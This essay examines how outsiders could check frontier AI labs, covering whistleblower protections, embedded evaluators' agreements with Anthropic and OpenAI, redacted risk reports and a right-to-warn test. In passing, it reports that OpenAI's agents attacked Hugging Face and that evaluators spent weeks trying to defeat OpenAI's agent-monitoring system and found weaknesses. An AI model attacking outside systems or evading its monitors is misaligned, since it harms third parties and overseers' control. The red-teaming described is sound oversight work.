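Governments that want to limit AI by treaty would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since each would need to know whether the others were complying. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three rely on equipment: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

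Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, whereas the equipment needs much more research before it could withstand a determined cheat. But they also say it is unclear how effective such programmes would be, because that depends on "the number and loyalty of accomplices", which are n and q in the calculation above. The whistleblowing they have in mind is narrow in scope and never public, which is less than the 2024 letter asked for.

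Each layer can make up for another's weakness. Power readings might show that the machines the engineer maintains went idle on day six, but she knows the reason, which is that the lab had moved the launch date. If frightened staff have a 44 percent chance of reporting a breach and the sensors have an independent 50 percent chance of detecting it, there is a 72 percent chance that the breach is reported or detected.

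Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", which is doubtful for whistleblowing and interviews. Both rely on the same employees, so a company or state that frightens its staff weakens both. Their working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, draws on 18 expert interviews and a review of earlier research. It describes how the layers might work, but nobody has yet tried them together.

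Still, an employee who answers an investigator's question takes a smaller risk than a whistleblower who volunteers information, especially if the investigator questions everybody on the team. Suppose each of the four people who read the job logs has a 5 percent chance of coming forward unprompted but a 30 percent chance of answering truthfully when asked. The chance of learning about day six then rises from 19 percent to 76 percent if an investigator asks all four. Lying to an investigator is also harder than saying nothing, because four accounts of why the test stopped would have to match. Baker and colleagues say better lie-detection technology might help one day, but warn that governments could abuse it.

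### Anthropic's agreement with METR

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access like an employee's, who can ask those questions and then read the logs. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

Negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have lab employees watch the evaluators at work, which would deter anyone with something awkward to tell the evaluators. Anthropic said the story didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and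 OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced a fairly generous agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

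If the engineer worked there, she could walk over to a METR researcher's desk and explain what she had seen. The researcher could look up the logs, ask the other three about them and publish the result. Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits, but the fact that the test stopped on day six falls into none of these categories.

Two of these exclusions could matter. If Anthropic's lawyers investigated a complaint, their notes might be privileged, in which case METR would see the logs but not the company's account of why someone stopped the test. The exclusion of model architecture is more serious, because architecture affects how much of a model's reasoning people can read. The Information's disputed story about Astra made a claim of that kind. An evaluator working under Anthropic's terms might notice that a model's written reasoning had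 become less informative, but couldn't examine the design to find out why.

METR's access is also the exception. Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish anything. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A lab could assign its most embarrassing subjects to the lowest tier and control what evaluators published about them, while truthfully saying that it had independent evaluators.

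### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI began more cautiously, giving METR's team on the Hugging Face investigation six days on site over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described in their report as "significantly worse" than a human researcher's. Reuters reported that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information, though the researchers said their main conclusions survived (summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* (2026)). In a later, narrower exercise, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. METR announced in October that they had found several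 new weaknesses.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares two of these assessors' agreements with OpenAI to METR's agreement with Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
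| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the lab can withhold | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Material it can't technically share, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns | Models and documents it hasn't approved |
| Publication | No veto; METR can dispute redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can explain their effect | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

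METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in one very large training run, and a possible second would cover monitoring. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its independence is also hard to judge, because The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

Transluce can expect wider access in a second, eight-week assessment early in 2027. Apollo kept the right to explain publicly which questions it couldn't assess and why, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the arrangement. This right is valuable because it lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one.

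The terms that matter to a would-be whistleblower cover conversations with Apollo's team. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the team, it must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries a National Public Radio report. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet.

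A company has a fair reason for some of this, since an evaluator shouldn't publish one employee's rumour as a finding. Requiring independent confirmation would be enough to address that concern. But under the rule about unapproved staff, the company learns who has approached the evaluator before the evaluator has heard the complaint, so the engineer would be no safer than if she had complained to her manager.

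The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four pilots examines whether OpenAI is keeping its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers criticised the terms. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw assessors haggling with the company over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, concluded that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much about it. thezvi welcomed the pilots as a first step but agreed that they fell well short of Altman's promise. The pilots are probably good tests of the models, but on present terms they are a poor test of whether the company does what it says.

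### Redactions, and what evaluators have found anyway

In May 2026 the evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating research, and judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

The November assessment of Anthropic came closer to exposing a broken promise. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report, which METR read, described an overall speed-up beyond that factor as plausible. METR calculated from the company's own figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Ajeya Cotra of METR then wrote that,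 from her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework. The public statement was not exactly false, but it hid how close the company was to being wrong. An employee who had read both versions could have made the same point, but at much greater risk to her career.

METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drove the speed-up would help others go faster. He promised a further report on where Anthropic stood against its own framework. This work began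 before the embedded agreement and is separate from it.

McCandlish's reason is serious, and it would apply equally to a whistleblower who published the same details. But the redactions leave the public trusting METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. It had also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it doesn't depend on any one lab for its survival. But it does depend on labs for access, and it has had security incidents, including the theft of a key for public AI models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

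Employees and evaluators are most useful together, because an employee can report that something happened and an evaluator can confirm it. Evaluators who stay for six weeks or four months will miss whatever happens after they leave, and even METR's six people at Anthropic can't read every log, so they need somebody to tell them where to look. A lab that wanted this to work would let any employee speak to its evaluators without telling the company, and would let the evaluators check whether it is keeping the commitments in its own safety framework.

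## Whether a right to warn should be a condition on frontier labs

An evaluator who works down the corridor from the engineer will hear about day six only if she feels free to mention it. Many campaigners want the public to judge labs by whether their staff have that freedom. People who agree with them may mean any of four claims:

1. Granting a right to warn is good practice.
2. It is necessary, so a lab without it has no legitimate claim to build frontier AI.
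3. It is sufficient, so a lab that grants it has done enough.
4. The law should require it.

A right to warn could be a condition for working at a lab, a legal requirement, or a condition for a lab's legitimacy, and someone can accept one of these without the others. A libertarian might refuse to work for a lab that gags its staff and still oppose a law against gagging. Someone who thinks nobody should build frontier AI can support the law while denying that obeying it would make any lab legitimate.

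### Who holds which view

Almost everyone accepts that a right to warn is good practice. Even Joshua Achiam, who thought the 2024 letter reckless, wrote that whistleblower protections "have to exist in some form". Transformer suggested that good internal channels could act as a "pressure valve" for the companies.

The letter's signatories come closest to the necessity claim. According to a post reproduced in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, Neel Nanda believed that "any lab seeking to make AGI must prove itself worthy of public trust", and called a protected right to whistleblow "a key first step". On a strict reading, the requirement is trustworthiness, and the right to warn is only where a lab should start proving it. Jacob Hilton wrote that the public can't hold AI companies to their commitments unless it is confident that staff can speak out safely. That makes the right necessary for accountability,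 but a condition of legitimacy only if an unaccountable lab is illegitimate. Neither said that a lab that doesn't grant the right should stop work.

Hardly anyone openly defends the claim that a right to warn is sufficient, though a lab benefits if people assume it. Those who oppose building frontier AI at all would reject it. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a simpler demand, which a hotline doesn't meet: "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that" (Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

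The legal claim has the widest range of supporters. Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who represented Daniel Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees for free, argued that staff have a legal right to report illegal conduct but not conduct that is merely unsafe, and called on labs to adopt the letter's principles. Koch and his co-authors argue that under voluntary self-policing a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Some lab leaders also accept legislation. Jack Clark, then Anthropic's head of policy, praised SB 53, which includes a whistleblower clause, for its "meaningful transparency requirements". Industry groups such as the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill, but according to Transformer, no individual AI company openly did so.

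### The argument for necessity

The necessity claim is the most contested of the four. A common argument for it runs like this:

1. A lab that defends its work by pointing to its care for safety is asking the public to trust it.
2. Trust is unearned if nobody could find out that it was misplaced.
3. Letting staff warn people costs a careful lab little.
4. A lab's refusal is therefore evidence that it is less careful than it claims.

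The conclusion falls short of the necessity claim, because a lab might refuse a right to warn out of excessive caution and still be careful in everything else. To show that such a lab is illegitimate, an advocate has to rely mainly on the premise about unearned trust. On that version of the argument, a company that exposes people to a serious risk owes them a way to find out if its assurances are false, even if they happen to be true. This doesn't depend on the lab being careless, but it assumes that nothing else would work as well as a right to warn.

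### Labs that don't ask for trust

Anthropic asks for trust. Its chief executive, Wiblin notes, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, so his case for building it anyway must be that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. A lab whose leaders thought the dangers exaggerated would not make that argument. A condition that applied only to labs that ask for trust would therefore exempt those whose leaders worry least.

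The argument is stronger if it starts from the risk. Whatever a lab's leaders believe, its models may harm people outside the lab who haven't agreed to that. Nanda's "any lab" suggests this wider version. The difference matters less now in California, where SB 53 makes every large developer publish a safety framework, and so make promises that the public might want to check.

William Saunders calls trust "a poor way to relate to any corporation" and wants employees and the public to be able to tell whether a company is respecting the letter's principles (Saunders). That supports the second premise, since people who can check a promise have less need to trust whoever made it.

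### Other ways to find out

A lab's record is not enough to defend it, because the record includes only the failures that have come to light. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. They add that the company kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman responded that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked".

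Embedded evaluators are a more serious alternative. If a lab gave them permanent access to everything and let them publish and talk to anyone, they might find the six-day test without the engineer's help. No lab has offered that. For example, thezvi reports that Apollo faces limits at OpenAI on publishing what employees tell it. Evaluators still need staff who can speak, so the premise holds for now, but it could fail if their access improved enough.

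### Security and candour

Labs have good reason to worry about insiders. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department said that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

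No serious version of a right to warn would protect someone who planted a recorder. The same article also shows how silence can damage security. Five people told the newspaper that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and that some staff concluded management cared more about keeping pace with rivals. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protecting its technology. But if the warnings were accurate, acting on them would have made the company safer from spies.

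The burden a right to warn places on labs depends on who may receive the warning. Bullock and Arnold call protections like those in the federal whistleblower bill minimally burdensome, because a company only has to refrain from retaliating, not delay a product or follow any particular safety practice. Wilson and colleagues also think lawmakers can design protections that avoid exposing trade secrets. These arguments are convincing for criticism based on public facts and for reports to the board or a regulator, but much less so for giving confidential facts to a newspaper, because the lab can't undo the disclosure if the employee has misjudged the facts.

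Achiam feared that a right to warn would damage candour, with product teams no longer inviting safety staff to meetings. A manager has some reason to exclude a colleague who threatens to go to the press, but much less reason to exclude one who might write to the board. Achiam would prefer that leaders informally let staff worry in public, but informal permission is uncertain. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Tomek Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and "very happy" to be allowed to say so (thezvi). OpenAI denies that it dismissed him for speaking out, but his former colleagues have no written rule on whether they may still post such things.

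### What a refusal reveals

The cost matters because it determines how much outsiders can learn from a refusal. Imagine 100 labs, half of them careful and half careless. If the right is cheap for a careful lab, perhaps 10 of the 50 careful labs refuse it out of nervousness, along with 30 of the careless ones. The chance that a lab which refuses is careful is then:

10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25 percent

If the right is burdensome to grant, 25 careful labs might refuse. The chance that a refusing lab is careful would then be 25 ÷ 55, or about 45 percent, and an outsider would learn almost nothing from the refusal. An outsider should therefore count a ban on staff talking to regulators heavily against a lab, but count only lightly a refusal to promise protection for people who give confidential documents to reporters.

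### Policies that a lab adopts and ignores

Labs can publish a good policy and punish people anyway, and a careless lab loses little by making a promise it doesn't intend to keep. Suppose that 40 of the 50 careful labs publish a policy and 38 of the careless ones copy them. The chance that a lab with a policy is careful is then 40 ÷ 78, or 51 percent, hardly higher than if we didn't know whether it had a policy.

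A policy also leaves labs many quiet ways to punish critics. Beth Barnes, the former OpenAI researcher who founded METR, lists several in the post that *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* reproduces. A lab might be "a bit less excited" to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against her, or make life harder for her colleagues. Labs are also good at identifying leakers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* says that companies count how often each employee opened a leaked document, since somebody agonising over whether to leak it will probably reread it. This could identify the engineer, who has surely opened the day-six logs many times.

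The objection is right that a policy proves little, but it doesn't show that a lab can do without one. A lab with no policy can punish people just as easily, and nobody can then show that it broke its word. thezvi argues that OpenAI can now convince its staff that safety advocacy won't hurt their careers only with "costly or otherwise credible signals". Promoting a well-known internal critic might be one, because a lab that wanted silence wouldn't do it. Outsiders judging a lab should therefore give more weight to its conduct than to the wording of its policy.

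### The competition objection

If only conscientious labs accept the condition, its burdens give less careful labs an advantage. Some rivals would welcome a careful lab slowing down or dropping out.

The handicap is probably small. If an employee's warning delayed one release in five by two weeks, the average delay would be less than three days per release. Much of that delay would come from commitments the lab had already made, not from the right to warn. Restarting the cyberattack test would delay the engineer's lab by fourteen working days, but it had already promised the public those days. The condition may also help a lab to recruit. According to AIWI, two of the letter's signatories who had left OpenAI, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, though AIWI doesn't give openness as the reason.

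Leaks of technical secrets could be a larger handicap, but a right to warn only regulators and the board carries little of that risk. Competition is therefore a good objection to one lab adopting a broad right alone, but not to a narrow right. It is also a reason for legislation, which would bind all the labs within a country's reach, though not those in other countries.

### Why meeting the condition isn't enough

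If its former researcher Jacob Coxon is right, Anthropic is the best example of a lab that lets its staff criticise it freely and is still reckless. When Coxon resigned in September, key colleagues still at the company publicly endorsed his view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). That is about as much open criticism as any company tolerates. Yet Coxon's post, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly".

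David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI points to another weakness. He led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, and he left the same week it dismissed Korbak and his two colleagues. He thinks the industry has to look beyond specific rules or laws and examine its culture. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that without a safety culture there is "no hope", because people determined to game the rules will always find a way.

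A warning also needs someone who can act on it. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups wrote that the federal whistleblower bill "only fulfils its potential if we have meaningful AI laws". Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, even an official who received a timely warning could have had limited power to act. According to Wiblin, a federal order to halt a model's training would have expired after 45 days, and the government would have had to prove its whole case again to renew it.

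People who think labs should not build these systems at all have a more basic objection, which is that telling the public about a danger doesn't mean the public has agreed to bear it. If the engineer's lab published all her logs and released the model anyway, her neighbours would know about the danger but be no safer.

### Should the law require it?

The case for a legal requirement is strongest for the least burdensome parts of the right. A law can forbid a company to punish someone for going to an official and void any contract that says otherwise. Bullock and Arnold found support for AI whistleblower bills from unexpected people, including Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who usually puts innovation first. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led an attempt to pre-empt state AI laws, also introduced the House version of the federal whistleblower bill.

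Contradictory state rules, the usual worry, are less of a problem for protections against retaliation than for technical standards, because a company that retaliates against nobody complies with every state's protections. But states could set different requirements for reporting channels, with one demanding monthly updates and another quarterly ones.

The law is poorly suited to other parts of a right to warn. A court can order a lab to reinstate an employee, but it can't make managers include her in meetings. Legislators have good reason to be cautious about protecting disclosures to the press, because a statute has to treat careful and disgruntled engineers alike. A lab can go further than the law requires by promising not to punish careful public disclosure, and people can learn something about the lab from that promise because it is voluntary.

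### A test for outsiders

A stranger with a few hours and an internet connection could judge a lab on five items.

| Item | What to ask | Where to look | Can public evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit terms | Has the lab dropped bans on criticism, and can critics keep and sell the shares they have earned? | Contracts that have become public, statements by former staff | Mostly |
| Published policy | Can anyone read the full policy, and does it cover breaches of the safety framework? | The lab's website | Yes |
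| Board and regulator access | Can staff reach an independent director and any regulator without going through managers? | The policy | On paper only |
| Public-disclosure clause | Does the lab say when it won't punish someone who goes public? | The policy | Yes, for whether the clause exists |
| Conduct in disputes | When the lab dismisses a critic, does it give written reasons and let someone independent check them? | Press reports, court filings, both sides' statements | Seldom |

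The question about exit terms should also cover what people signed when they joined. Hilton noted that under OpenAI's joining agreements, staff could once lose vested equity if the company dismissed them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality, though OpenAI has since withdrawn that clause. The question should cover share sales too, because a lab could remove every ban on criticism and still use them to keep former staff dependent on its goodwill. CNBC reported in 2024 that in at least two sales, OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million of equity but former employees only $2 million.

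Outsiders can't read a lab's private contracts, but former employees can say what they signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* kept a public spreadsheet of which former staff were free to speak and updated it as they came forward, and anyone could do the same for another lab.

An outsider assessing a lab needs a rule for missing information. On the four items about a lab's written terms, "can't tell" should count as a failure, because the lab could easily settle the question by publishing the terms. On conduct in disputes, the answer should stay "can't tell", since privacy and the law may prevent a company from explaining a dismissal. The three OpenAI dismissals fall in this second group, because National Public Radio reported both sides' accounts and outsiders can't check either. An outsider could still ask whether the company gave its reasons in writing, and all three researchers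 say it did not.

By this test, OpenAI in December 2026 would pass on its published policy and largely pass on exit terms. It would partly pass on access, because staff may go to regulators but managers control most of what reaches the board. It would fail on public disclosure, except perhaps in Europe. Its conduct in disputes would remain uncertain, though the missing written reasons count against it. A lab that published nothing would fail all four written items, even if it treated its staff better than OpenAI does.

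### When a lab fails

Public pressure is the obvious response, and it has worked before. OpenAI gave up its exit terms because of press coverage, at a time when the law offered Kokotajlo "scant protection", as Sayidali and colleagues put it. Wiblin described Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, as "not enthusiastic" about firm safety commitments made under such pressure. Shah thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest force in making AI systems technically safe. A promise not to punish people won't become outdated as the science changes, though a technical commitment can.

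Refusing to work at the lab is a stronger step, and it is easiest before accepting a job. A researcher with several offers can ask to see each lab's whistleblowing policy and exit terms, and turn down any lab that won't show them. The choice is harder for people who already work there. Mowshowitz argues that people who quit while raising the alarm have clearly had an effect. But if everyone who would report a shortened test leaves, nobody will be left to report the next one.

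The blogger Scott Alexander argues against telling all worried staff to quit and wants those who stay to organise. In the United States, two or more employees who act together over working conditions already have some legal protection, and he thinks whistleblower rules count as a working condition. Supervisors are not covered, and he admits that some of his ideas may be at the edge of the law. His best point is that companies struggle to make believable promises because "there's nobody inside who can enforce them". A staff body that threatened to protest over a broken promise would make promises more believable, which would help honest executives as well as worried engineers (Astral Codex Ten).

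Customers, investors, governments and job boards could also withdraw their support. They should compare labs first, because abandoning one that fails on a single item could send money and talent to one that fails on all five. It would be sensible to tell the lab which items it fails, set a deadline for fixing them, and then stop recommending its jobs or buying its products if nothing changes. People who think no lab should be building frontier AI would skip these steps and withdraw support from every lab.

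Taken literally, the necessity claim means a lab that fails the condition should stop frontier development until it passes. This is less drastic than it sounds, because a lab could correct its written terms within weeks, much faster than it could prove its models safe. If it had unfairly dismissed someone for a warning, it would also have to admit the mistake, compensate them and offer them their job back.
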